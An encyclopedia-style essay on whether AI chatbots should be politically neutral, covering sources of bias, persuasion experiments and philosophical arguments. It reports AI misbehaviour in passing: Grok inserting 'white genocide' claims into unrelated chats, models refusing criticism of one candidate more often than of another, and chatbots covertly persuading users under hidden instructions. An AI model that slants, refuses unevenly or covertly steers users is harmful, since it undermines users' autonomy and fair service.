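# Political neutrality as a design target for AI chatbots, and whether differing biases across providers are acceptable

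## What political neutrality means for a chatbot

For an AI chatbot, political neutrality means not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Users ask chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude about abortion, immigration, taxes and elections, so the companies that offer them (the providers) must decide how the answers should treat opposing views. Developers, governments and researchers disagree about the aim. Some want balance, others want chatbots to state their leanings openly or present a range of viewpoints, and some hold that one chatbot's slant does little harm as long as rival chatbots slant other ways.

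Estimates of how many people ask chatbots about politics depend on how broadly the question is worded. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults from October 2026. About half of US adults use chatbots for something, but only 8% said they were using them for information about that year's elections. Of that 8%, 76% looked up candidates' positions and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a news report on the same survey. The share was much larger in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March poll of 1,000 US adults that asked a broader question. In that poll, 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves about 44% who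 do. In Britain, the UK AI Security Institute put the share at 13% of eligible voters around the 2024 general election, or 32% of chatbot users.

### One question, several answers

Should the United States abolish the death penalty or keep it? Facts bear on the question, such as whether executions deter murder and how often courts convict the innocent, but two people who agree on all of them can still disagree about punishment. A chatbot could respond in at least five ways:

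- decline to answer, or slide off to a related fact, such as how many states allow executions;
- take a side, and argue for abolition as if that settled the matter;
- take a side and say so, adding that the answer leans left and that many people reject it;
- set out the case for abolition and the case for retention;
- match the user, favouring abolition for someone who sounds liberal and retention for someone who sounds conservative.

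*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) sorts answers in much the same way and points out that even an evasive answer can be slanted. If a user asks how much of the budget should go to schools and the chatbot replies only that the current share is 30%, the user may take this as an endorsement of 30%. The paper also classifies the answers that four models of the time gave to 3,000 prompts asking for a political opinion. OpenAI's GPT-4o set out several viewpoints in 99.3% of cases. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so in about 8%. GPT-4o also did the classifying, and a human check of a small sample found only 75% agreement, so the gap between GPT-4o and R1 is more reliable than the exact percentages.

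Chatbots have given visibly different answers to the death penalty question. Andy Hall and two co-authors put it to models available by late summer 2025, then asked a representative sample of Americans whether each answer slanted, and which way. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture*, published by Free Systems, that respondents saw the answer from Alibaba's Qwen as quite left-slanted, Gemini's as neutral and Amazon Nova's as fairly right-slanted. The ratings measure perceived slant, the leaning that human readers see in an answer.

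Matching the user is harder to recognise, because the user often asks for it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a self-described liberal Democrat who consulted Claude before the primary for mayor of Los Angeles. She asked for well-regarded progressive sources and for help voting strategically to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a city councillor, Nithya Raman. This advice served a goal that she had supplied, although naming a candidate looks like taking a side. Most of the argument about neutrality concerns the default answer, which is what a chatbot says when neither the user nor an operator (a business that builds its own product on the model) has asked for a particular viewpoint.

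### How a chatbot acquires a leaning

A chatbot can acquire a political leaning at every stage of its development. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. The model learns whatever patterns help with prediction, including which opinions tend to accompany which topics. If most of the text about the death penalty argues against it, the model will tend to continue a passage on the subject by arguing against it too.

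In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training text of three models for which it is public: Pythia-12B, Falcon2-11B and OLMo 3 7B. They drew large random samples of documents and had two other language models label each one left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the text used for the first stage of training (pre-training), only 5.4% of documents on average were labelled left- or right-leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.66 and 6.29 to one. The true gap may be wider, because on a test set of news articles the labelling method correctly identified only 59% of the left-leaning articles, compared with 75% of the right-leaning ones.

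The researchers then compared the text with the models' answers on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. For each issue, they scored the text as (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O is the number that oppose it. They scored the models on 239 statements from European voting-advice tools, collecting 2,160 answers to each statement across many wordings. The two sets of scores were strongly correlated, with an average r of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match.

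That association is strong, but each correlation is based on only eight points, and the one for Pythia was weaker (0.66) and not statistically significant. The pre-training datasets also correlated with one another at r = 0.96, so a model's answers would probably have matched another model's training text almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues make no causal claim, and they did not retrain a model on different text to see whether its answers changed.

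The later stages of training use far less text. Developers give the model sample conversations to imitate, then train it on comparisons between answers, in which people or another model have marked the better one. Raters who prefer answers that lean one way will teach the model to lean that way, even if they don't notice the preference. OLMo 3 is the only one of the three models with public data for these stages. Political documents were rarer in that data, at 2.46% on average, but more lopsided. The sample conversations had about 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, and the comparisons had about 4.5. The model's stances kept the direction they had after pre-training and grew firmer on most issues.

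Providers also write rules. Anthropic trains Claude on a written list of principles, a method called Constitutional AI, and Fisher and colleagues suspect this explains some of the caution they saw in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model offered several viewpoints 69% of the time when asked about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where the researchers wanted a straight answer. Finally, the provider or an operator can place a block of instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It can include an instruction to stay out of subjective political questions, which the provider can change without any new training.

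### Four senses of "neutral"

Whether a chatbot with such a history counts as neutral depends on what "neutral" means. Political philosophers have debated this for decades in relation to the state, asking whether a government may favour one conception of the good life, such as a religious one, over its rivals. Fisher and colleagues apply the same ideas to private companies that develop AI. This needs some care, because Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, argues that fairness gives governments a reason to be neutral that does not apply in the same way to individuals, and a company that answers questions for millions of people is not quite like either.

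Patten distinguishes four parts of a state action that could be neutral: the aim of a policy, the justification for it, the policy itself, and its likely effects. He groups the first two as the intentions behind the policy.

John Rawls's formulation, which Fisher and colleagues quote, defines neutrality by intent. It says the state should do nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine" over another. A comprehensive doctrine is a person's general view of life, of right and wrong, and of the good. By this standard of neutral intent, a provider is neutral on the death penalty if nobody there set out to win support for abolishing or keeping it. Even a model that absorbed a political leaning from web text is neutral in this sense if the provider was merely inattentive and nobody planned the leaning.

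Neutral justification requires that the reason for a choice not be that one side's view is better. A choice can meet this requirement even if its intent is not neutral. Suppose a provider has its chatbot argue for the death penalty to please a government that favours it. The provider intends to promote one side, but its reason is commercial and involves no judgement about punishment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, some philosophers prefer to judge neutrality by justification rather than intent because officials' aims are often mixed and hard to see, whereas officials give their justifications in public.

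A policy is neutral in effect if, measured against some suitable baseline, it can be expected to help no side more than another. Even a carefully balanced answer on the death penalty could fail this test. If most readers already know the arguments for keeping the death penalty but not those for abolishing it, the answer may move them towards abolition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of state neutrality usually mention this sense only to set it aside.

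Patten himself proposes equal treatment. In his example, legislators who have no opinion on whether the majority religion is true make it the official religion because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority. Their aim and justification are neutral between faiths, but the policy is not. Patten concludes that neutrality should be judged by whether the policy itself gives rival conceptions equivalent help or hindrance. For a chatbot, that means asking whether abolitionists and retentionists get comparable space, quality of argument and respect. This is also the kind of neutrality that outsiders can check most easily, because they can read the chatbot's answers. Measuring effects requires an experiment on readers, and judging intent or justification requires some access to the people who made the decisions.

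Each of the four can be met in part. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". An answer with four arguments for abolition and two for retention is closer to equal treatment than an answer with four and none. Raz did not advocate a neutral state, because he thought strict neutrality would endanger valuable parts of a culture that need public support. He also distinguished two doctrines called neutrality: that the state should not take sides between conceptions of the good, and that it should not appeal to them at all when justifying its actions. Patten relaxes the demand differently. He holds that the state has a weighty reason to be neutral but that other reasons can outweigh it, so a policy might depart a long way from neutrality and still be right.

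### One answer, one chatbot, all chatbots

Neutrality also depends on the level at which it is judged. Fisher and colleagues distinguish three: a single answer, all of one chatbot's answers, and all the chatbots in use.

A chatbot's responses can each be neutral alone but partisan together. If it refuses to write an essay against the death penalty, the refusal alone favours neither side, but if it then writes the essay in favour, the pair shows a leaning. Fisher and colleagues define "uniform neutrality" for a whole chatbot as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L): the answer M gives to request x should stay roughly the same whether the accompanying information about the user is K or L. Someone who asks where to register to vote should get equally useful help in a conservative state and in a liberal one. Fisher and colleagues extend the idea to parallel topics, so a chatbot that speaks warmly of Barack Obama should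 speak about as warmly of Donald Trump. Such a chatbot is consistent, even though each of its answers takes a side when read separately. Adapting answers to the user's views deliberately breaks uniform neutrality, but they still list it as a kind of neutrality, on the grounds that the chatbot then imposes no view of its own.

When neutrality is judged across all chatbots together, no single one has to be neutral. Fisher and colleagues require only that chatbots' answers to the same question vary enough, which they write as a variance above some threshold k. Variance measures how spread out the answers are but not where they are centered, so a group of chatbots ranging from the moderate left to the far left could satisfy the formula.

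### The positions in dispute

Supporters of neutrality want a chatbot's default answers to give opposing sides a comparable hearing, much as many people expect of public-service media or a civil servant. Fisher and colleagues hold that complete neutrality is impossible, in theory and in practice, but that developers should approximate it. Hall argues that a chatbot should lay out the competing positions where values are at stake or the evidence is mixed, and state the answer where the evidence is overwhelming. Advocates of disclosure would accept a leaning as long as the provider tells users about it. Viewpoint pluralists want a chatbot to express several reasonable views, while others would let it adopt the views of each user. According to the offsetting argument, one provider's bias is acceptable because other providers have different biases. People also disagree about whether companies,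 a government or the public should choose among these approaches.

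## The case for making neutrality the target

Most arguments for neutrality assume that a chatbot's political leaning affects its users. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some have people discuss politics with a chatbot that hasn't been told to persuade them, to see whether it shifts their opinions anyway. Others instruct the chatbot to persuade, which shows how much a provider could influence users if it tried.

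### Influence that nobody intended

Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, ran an experiment with 935 registered US voters while Joe Biden was still running against Donald Trump. They had 695 participants discuss the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges, while the other 240 wrote down their own thoughts. Participants divided 100 points between the candidates to show how much they favoured each. Among those who chatted, Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4, and his lead in voting intentions grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Compared with writing, chatting added 1.5 to 2.3 points to Biden's score, depending on the model. Undecided voters moved most, and Biden's supporters hardly moved.

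The researchers told the models to include their "own subjective thoughts", according to *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025), but did not ask them to persuade anyone. The experiment is therefore a better guide to chatbots that take sides than to chatbots giving their ordinary default answers.

Newer models had no measurable effect on people's views without instructions to argue a side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, since updated with 2026 models) reports an experiment in which 1,523 Americans were asked about proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Participants either had a three-minute chat first or went straight to the question. The chats used models that leaned left or right on the topic. Some were told only to stay on the subject, and these moved people by −0.2 percentage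 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Others had hidden instructions to argue their side, which added 10.6 points. A chat with a model told to present both sides had no detectable effect.

This does not refute the small effect that Potter and colleagues found. The newer experiment's margin of error is wide enough that uninstructed left-leaning models could have moved an evenly split group roughly five points to the left. Both experiments also measured opinions right after a single conversation, so neither shows what happens when someone consults the same chatbot for years.

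### Chatbots told to persuade

The evidence on deliberate persuasion is much stronger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 models that argued for set positions on 707 political issues in conversations with nearly 77,000 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after conversations averaging nine minutes. On average, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than people who had no persuasive conversation. The study estimates that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

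*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports similar experiments on national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American experiment randomly matched each of 2,306 people with a chatbot that argued for either Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* The chatbots had the most effect on people who opposed the candidate the chatbot supported. The shifts were larger than those video advertisements usually achieve, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters*. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, Nature Asia (2025) notes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions,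 and found the AI more persuasive.

### A change of mind is not proof of bias

Stray explains why a neutral chatbot can still change people's minds. If the evidence favours one side, people who hear it should move towards that side. Suppose a developer trained a model on experiments like these and penalised it whenever a user's voting intention moved. The model would learn to keep voting intentions unchanged, and it could do so by withholding good arguments, hiding important facts or lying.

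Whether the Biden shift shows that the models were biased depends on how they produced it. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle's commentary on the *Science* and *Nature* studies, adds that good arguments can work only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. Persuasion by AI often fails to meet that condition. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, it became more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. If this reasoning is right, a provider should aim to present each side fairly and accept whatever effect follows. That aim is closer to Patten's equal treatment than to neutrality of effect.

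### Autonomy

People are entitled to make up their own minds about politics. A chatbot that favours one side without their knowledge makes part of the decision for them, because it selects the reasons they see. Providers should therefore keep such slants out of their default answers. Hall makes a version of this argument in Free Systems' *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, drawing on the American free-speech tradition, in which citizens hear rival claims and judge for themselves. An experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues shows the danger. Participants' views shifted even though they did not know that the model had hidden instructions to argue for one side.

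A chatbot's political slant undermines users' autonomy when it is hidden. Someone who picks a conservative chatbot, or knows that theirs leans left, may be able to discount the slant, and researchers have used deliberately biased chatbots to test whether people can. Hall, who discloses consulting income from Meta and the investment firm a16z crypto, wants companies to offer users an open choice of viewpoints after a neutral first answer. Neutrality can also limit autonomy. If a user asks for a libertarian critique of a tax and gets a survey of all opinions, the chatbot has not respected her choice. Autonomy therefore supports a neutral default, but it gives no reason to refuse people who want something else.

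### Reasonable disagreement

Careful and well-informed people disagree about the death penalty because they weigh justice, mercy and public safety differently. An AI company has no special insight into how to weigh them, so it should not present one answer as correct. Fisher and colleagues give this as one reason for neutrality. Stray adds that, in practice, a popular chatbot has to answer thousands or millions of contested questions that its designers never considered. In one study he describes, the answer to which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to depended on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani.

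The argument covers disputes about values, not settled facts. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) limits its definition of neutrality in the same way. The definition applies to whether a country should tax carbon, but not to whether the climate is changing.

Even within those limits, disagreement is a reason for modesty, which is compatible with having a view. A doctor who knows that her colleagues are divided over a treatment can still recommend it, say how confident she is and explain why others would not. A chatbot could do the same when asked about the death penalty. Reasonable people also disagree about neutrality, as Raz did with its defenders, so a provider that adopts it has taken a position on a question of values. A defender of neutrality might fairly reply that a doctor advises a few patients at a time while a chatbot gives the same advice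 to millions, but that objection is about the provider's power.

### Fair service

If two students pay the same subscription and one wants help with an essay against abortion and the other with an essay in favour, a chatbot open to everyone should help both equally well. A politically slanted chatbot does not. In 2024 Potter and colleagues put questions about 45 topics to 18 models and found this kind of gap. The models refused 35.6% of requests to describe the negative effects of Biden's policies, but only 16.9% of the same requests about Trump's. When they described positive effects, they wrote an average of 170 words for Biden and 147 for Trump. The demand for neutrality has precedents in older arguments over whether network companies and search engines should treat all content alike. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a study of how AI systems treat controversies about their own makers, also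 mentions these arguments.

This is the hardest argument for neutrality to dismiss, but it proves less than it seems to. A chatbot could write both essays equally well and still give its opinion when asked, so equal help does not require it to have no view. Treating both sides alike can also be unfair. Stray concedes that fairness can require more than neutrality when one side is much more powerful. If a government is persecuting a minority, an answer that gives equal space to the official account and the victims' account may favour the government, which already has many other ways to spread its account.

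### Power over public opinion

A few companies run the chatbots that most people use. These chatbots can change political opinions, and voters cannot remove the people who run these companies. The companies should therefore not push users towards one side, whether on purpose or through neglect. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok started inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and a company that wanted to steer opinion could be far subtler. A shared leaning could do harm even if no company intended it. Rozado (2025) warns in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that if most chatbots lean the same way, opinions across society may become more uniform.

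In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much a company could sway its users in secret. They recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot platform they had built, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

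The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers spread), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a yes-or-no vote on the policy, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller one is within the margin of error. The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, 40% of the covert group never saw it mentioned. That group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

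These results considerably weaken the argument, at least for covert steering through a chatbot's instructions, but do not refute it. Velez and colleagues did not train their models to be more persuasive, as a determined company could, and they note that even a small effect might matter in a close election. However, they expected it to be easy to change minds about basic income, so covert steering on abortion would probably achieve less.

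A company's own neutrality policy will not stop it if it is willing to manipulate its users in secret. The policy mainly helps outsiders, who can compare the chatbot's answers with it and notice when the answers change. Large companies are also not the only ones that can make a chatbot persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to pick the most persuasive of the possible replies from a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, enough to match a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

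### A source both sides trust

Stray and colleagues argue that at least some widely used chatbots should be neutral, because people who disagree need a common source of information and will not trust one that favours their opponents. They accept that there are good arguments for building other chatbots for advocacy, but they think a single source that everyone trusts is better than several that rival groups trust separately.

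Some evidence suggests that perceived bias reduces trust. In Potter and colleagues' experiment, Trump supporters whose support held steady or grew tended to have a lower opinion of AI afterwards. A chatbot with a partisan reputation may also be worse at correcting people's misconceptions. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions when people saw it as biased. Rozado fears that the public will divide into people who treat AI as an authority and people who see it as a tool of manipulation.

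However, neutrality does not always produce trust. Partisans often see bias in carefully balanced news reports, a pattern psychologists call the hostile media effect. Trust may not require neutrality either, since Stray and colleagues note that mediators with close ties to one party sometimes settle conflicts successfully. A chatbot could also win trust by flattering each user, which would defeat the purpose of a common source. Stray and colleagues' survey is encouraging because people on both sides of 20 American issues gave balanced answers high approval, but approval of an answer is not the same as lasting trust in the company behind it.

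### Does a company have a government's duty?

Even if all these arguments succeeded, they would show only that neutrality is a good aim for companies, not that companies have a duty to be neutral. Philosophers who call neutrality a duty usually have governments in mind. A government taxes everyone, enforces its decisions and acts in the name of citizens who disagree with it, few of whom can leave. None of this is true of a chatbot provider. A provider also has a right to free speech, which Fisher and colleagues list among the reasons against neutrality.

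Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. This reach makes a company's choices about its chatbot matter more, but it doesn't show that the chatbot should be neutral. Popular preachers and bestselling novelists also reach millions, and few people think they must be neutral.

Market power comes closer to justifying a duty of neutrality, because part of what makes a government special is that people cannot escape it. Users can usually change chatbots in minutes, but that does little to protect them if they do not notice the slant, if every leading chatbot shares it, or if an employer or school chooses the chatbot. In those cases a company has something like a government's power over people, and the case for a duty is stronger.

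As an adviser, a chatbot may also owe its users a different duty, loyalty. A financial adviser must not steer clients into investments that pay her a secret commission, and Rozado proposes similar legal duties for AI in health care, finance and law. In politics, this duty would forbid a provider from exploiting users' trust to advance its own cause. But a loyal adviser need not be neutral. A lawyer takes her client's side, and Claude was loyal to the Los Angeles voter when it helped her oppose Spencer Pratt. Loyalty is a reason for neutrality mainly when the adviser does not know what the client wants, as is usual when a chatbot gives a default answer.

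Providers also make promises about neutrality. *Corporate Loyalty* quotes xAI's description of Grok as "politically neutral" and Anthropic's wish for Claude to be "unbiased and even-handed" by default. A company that attracts users with such statements owes those users a serious attempt to fulfill them. This is probably the firmest basis for a duty to pursue neutrality, but it binds only companies that make such promises, and they can withdraw them. These arguments do not settle whether a state may enforce neutrality. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises that question by imagining a government that orders chatbot companies to reflect diverse viewpoints.

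### Other roles that call for neutrality

People in several other roles accept limits on taking sides, but their reasons apply only partly to chatbots. British civil servants must serve whichever party is in power with equal commitment, much as a chatbot might help a socialist and a conservative equally well. But the work civil servants produce is not neutral, because they carry out the governing party's programme. An election gives them the authority to do this, and a chatbot has no such authority when it answers a user's request.

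Judges must not favour either party before they hear a case, but then they have to decide it. They can do so because the law gives them a standard, and they publish their reasons and face appeals. A chatbot has no agreed standard for deciding whether the death penalty is right, and it doesn't have to give a verdict.

Teachers are a closer match to chatbots, because people come to them to learn and tend to believe what they hear. English law bars schools from promoting partisan political views and requires them to present opposing views in a balanced way. The rule protects children, who have to attend and depend on their teachers for marks. Most chatbot users are adults who can leave, so the comparison works best for teenagers and for chatbots that schools provide.

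Universities are the most misleading precedent for chatbot neutrality. In 1967 a University of Chicago committee led by the law professor Harry Kalven argued that a university should not take collective positions on the political issues of the day, except when its mission is under threat. The committee wanted to leave individual professors and students free to argue for whatever they believed. A chatbot company has no faculty to protect by staying silent. If anything, Kalven's reasoning suggests that the company should keep quiet while its chatbots express different views, which is closer to viewpoint pluralism than to a single neutral voice.

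Newspapers show that private companies can adopt neutrality without any duty to do so. American journalists embraced objectivity in the early twentieth century partly because, as Stray says, appealing to all sides was good business. Papers could still endorse candidates, and many did. But a newspaper's readers can all see the same article, so critics can point out a slant and rivals can answer it. A chatbot answers in private and words its answers differently for each person, so outsiders have more trouble spotting a slant. This is a reason to expect more of chatbots than of newspapers.

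## Whether political neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues give five reasons to argue that nobody can achieve political neutrality. If they are right, the case for neutrality is much weaker. Four of the reasons come from political philosophy and apply to governments and newspapers as much as to chatbots, while the fifth concerns how developers build language models. Some of the philosophy comes from Iwasa's *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010), which defends and extends Raz's arguments against a neutral state.

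### Neutrality rests on values

Wanting a chatbot to be neutral already means taking a side on some questions. Fisher and colleagues point out that neutrality affirms tolerance and civility, which some political movements reject. For example, someone who thinks the state should enforce the one true religion would object to a chatbot that gives other religions a fair hearing. Iwasa quotes the legal scholar Michael Perry, who held that no argument for neutral politics can itself be neutral. Any such argument has to reject theocrats' and Stalinists' ideas of what politics is for in favor of another.

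People can act neutrally for reasons that are not themselves neutral. Patten calls neutrality a "downstream" value because it follows from other values. In his example, the United States stays out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep the friendship of Sweden, which is also staying out. That motive is not neutral, but the United States can still treat Denmark and Norway alike. Similarly, a provider can give opponents and supporters of the death penalty an equal hearing because it cares about its users' autonomy.

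Patten's argument limits how far neutrality can extend, because it gives a state no reason to be neutral towards people who would deny others a fair chance to live by their own views. A provider that followed him would leave some positions out of its balanced answers and would need to defend its choice.

### The centre is also a position

Moderates have political views too. If a chatbot answered every question about abortion by recommending a 15-week limit, people who want no limit and people who want a complete ban could both object.

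Iwasa illustrates the problem with numbers. If one citizen wants −4 units of some good and another wants 6, the state can be neutral by supplying 1, which is five units from each preference. But if a third citizen wants 1, supplying that amount favors her, and no other amount is equally far from all three preferences. With millions of citizens, an equally distant amount almost certainly doesn't exist. Iwasa adds that the state could approach neutrality by supplying an absurd amount, such as 1,000, which would disappoint everyone about equally.

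Whether 1,000 is more neutral depends on the measure. The three citizens would be 1,004, 994 and 999 units from what they want. Those distances are nearly equal in proportion, but the largest difference between any two is 10 units, compared with 5 if the state supplied 1. Disappointing everyone equally is also too easy to be a useful goal, so Stray and colleagues look for the answer that opposing groups approve of both equally and as highly as possible.

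A state has to settle on one amount, but a chatbot can describe the case for −4, for 1 and for 6 without recommending any of them. Iwasa's problem is therefore decisive against a chatbot that always argues for the middle, but much less serious for one that sets out the range. Some of the difficulty remains because the length of an answer is limited, so describing one position leaves less space for the others.

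### Silence favours the stronger side

In an example Iwasa borrows from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, two children ask their father for support in a quarrel. The older, stronger child will win whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. Fisher and colleagues also argue that doing nothing favours the stronger side, and they note that people have criticised neutrality on these grounds in the cases of American racism and wars between unequal countries. A chatbot that won't discuss the death penalty similarly favours the existing law, whatever it is, because the chatbot won't criticise it.

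Raz thought instead that the father who stays out of the quarrel is neutral, and that his neutrality is unfair to the younger child. If so, the example is a reason not to always be neutral, but it doesn't show that neutrality is impossible.

Raz argued that neutrality is impossible, using the example of Uruguay, which had no ties to either side when Somalia and Ethiopia were at war. Suppose Uruguay could have supplied both with a useful commodity that only one of them lacked, but supplied neither. This changed nothing for either side compared with the situation before the war, but it harmed the country with the shortage compared with a world in which Uruguay traded with both. Raz saw no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to the other. The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that whether Uruguay hindered the country with the shortage depends on what the warring countries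 could rationally expect from outsiders, but Iwasa objects that rational expectations can differ as well.

This is the most serious of the five arguments because it counts against even partial neutrality. Fisher and colleagues quote Raz's remark that neutrality can be a matter of degree, whereas Iwasa reads him as denying that a state can even approximate it. Raz titles the discussion in *The Morality of Freedom* "The Impossibility of Strict Political Neutrality". The two readings are easier to reconcile if degrees of neutrality make sense only after someone has fixed a baseline.

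Patten's standard of equal treatment avoids much of the trouble because it depends only on what each side receives, regardless of how well each side does afterwards. He imagines a town that opens a field to any team sport. There are too few cricketers to play a game, so softball players gain far more, but the town has given both groups the same right to use the field. A provider can similarly compare the help its chatbot gives one side's supporters with the help it gives their opponents.

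### Intent and effect are hard to verify

Nobody can directly observe a company's intentions or trace all of its chatbot's effects on public opinion. Fisher and colleagues conclude that people can't determine whether an attempt at neutrality has succeeded. But a chatbot can be neutral without anyone being able to prove it, just as a coin can be fair before anyone has tossed it often enough to be sure. Evidence can also reduce the uncertainty. Experiments on readers put bounds on the size of a chatbot's effect, and internal documents sometimes reveal a company's aims.

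Neutrality of effect is hard to verify, but the more serious problem is that it may be impossible. Patten observes that almost every policy helps some ways of life more than others, and that even basic liberties make it harder for unpopular ways of life to survive. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that Rawls also considered neutrality of effect impossible and abandoned it. A provider therefore should not promise that its chatbot will have politically neutral effects.

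Equal treatment is easier to check, but the measurements are imprecise. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had three AI models judge whether chatbots argued equally well for and against the same policies. The share of pairs of arguments rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%, depending on the judge. The judges agreed about which topics had the most uneven pairs and which side those pairs favoured, so these findings are more reliable than the overall percentages.

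### Training leaves some bias in every model

Models absorb political leanings from the text and human ratings used to train them. Their word choice is also partly random. Fisher and colleagues note that a model could therefore be neutral on average and still give a particular user a slanted answer.

The wording of a request may affect the political slant of a model's answer more than randomness does. Amayuelas and colleagues asked 11 models to write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination, they collected ten passages in favour of a policy, ten against and ten meant to be neutral. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the passages for and against, then used it to place the neutral ones between the two sides. About 88% of the variation in placement was between passages by the same model on the same topic in the same language. That share did not change when the researchers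 removed the randomness from the models' word choice, so they attribute the variation to differences in the wording of their requests. Some of the variation probably also comes from the classifier, which was only moderately accurate on single passages.

Developers can reduce a model's bias with further training. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, by rewarding helpful answers and balanced framing of political topics. They then tested it on matched requests about subjects such as socialism and capitalism. Its score for even framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. On both measures, it beat every leading model they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

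A framing score of 61.5% is far from perfect, so these results support the claim that some bias remains. Fisher and colleagues go further and call neutrality in AI technically impossible. But they also describe the complete removal of bias as an unsolved research problem, which leaves open the possibility of a solution.

### Neutral among whom?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the government should pay for everyone's health care. In the United States, most people under 65 have private insurance, and politicians disagree about how far public insurance should extend. A balanced answer for Americans might present the case for a single public insurer and the case for private insurance and competition.

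Sweden already funds most health care through taxes, and no party in its parliament proposes to end that. Swedes argue about whether companies should profit from tax-funded care, whether private insurance should buy faster treatment, and whether the national government should take over hospitals from the regions. A chatbot answer balanced for American politics would give half its space to a position with little support in Sweden and would leave out what Swedes disagree about. One balanced for Swedish politics would assume tax funding, which many American conservatives would see as settling the main question in the left's favour.

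Suppose the government's role is rated from 0 (entirely private funding) to 10 (entirely public), with most American opinion between 3 and 9 and most Swedish opinion between 8 and 10. The American midpoint is then 6, which is outside the range of most Swedish opinion, where the midpoint is 9.

The political middle also moves over time. In the early 1960s the American Medical Association fought public insurance for the elderly as socialised medicine. Congress created that insurance, Medicare, in 1965, and politicians in both main parties now promise to protect it. An answer that gave half its space to the case against such a programme would have been balanced in 1962 but would look eccentric today.

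The political middle also differs between issues. In Stray and colleagues' survey of Americans, opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main divide between liberals and conservatives. A chatbot therefore cannot infer the middle position on unions from what moderates think about other issues.

Chatbots' answers vary with the language of the request, but this does not solve the problem because the variation does not seem to follow local opinion. Amayuelas and colleagues found that language explained 62% of the variation between combinations of model, topic and language, while the choice of model explained 12%. No language leaned the same way on every topic, and the shifts matched cultural values no better than chance. The study used only one set of translations, so their wording may explain part of the pattern. Still, a Swede writing in Swedish may get a different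 "neutral" answer than an American writing in English would, without getting one that reflects Swedish debate.

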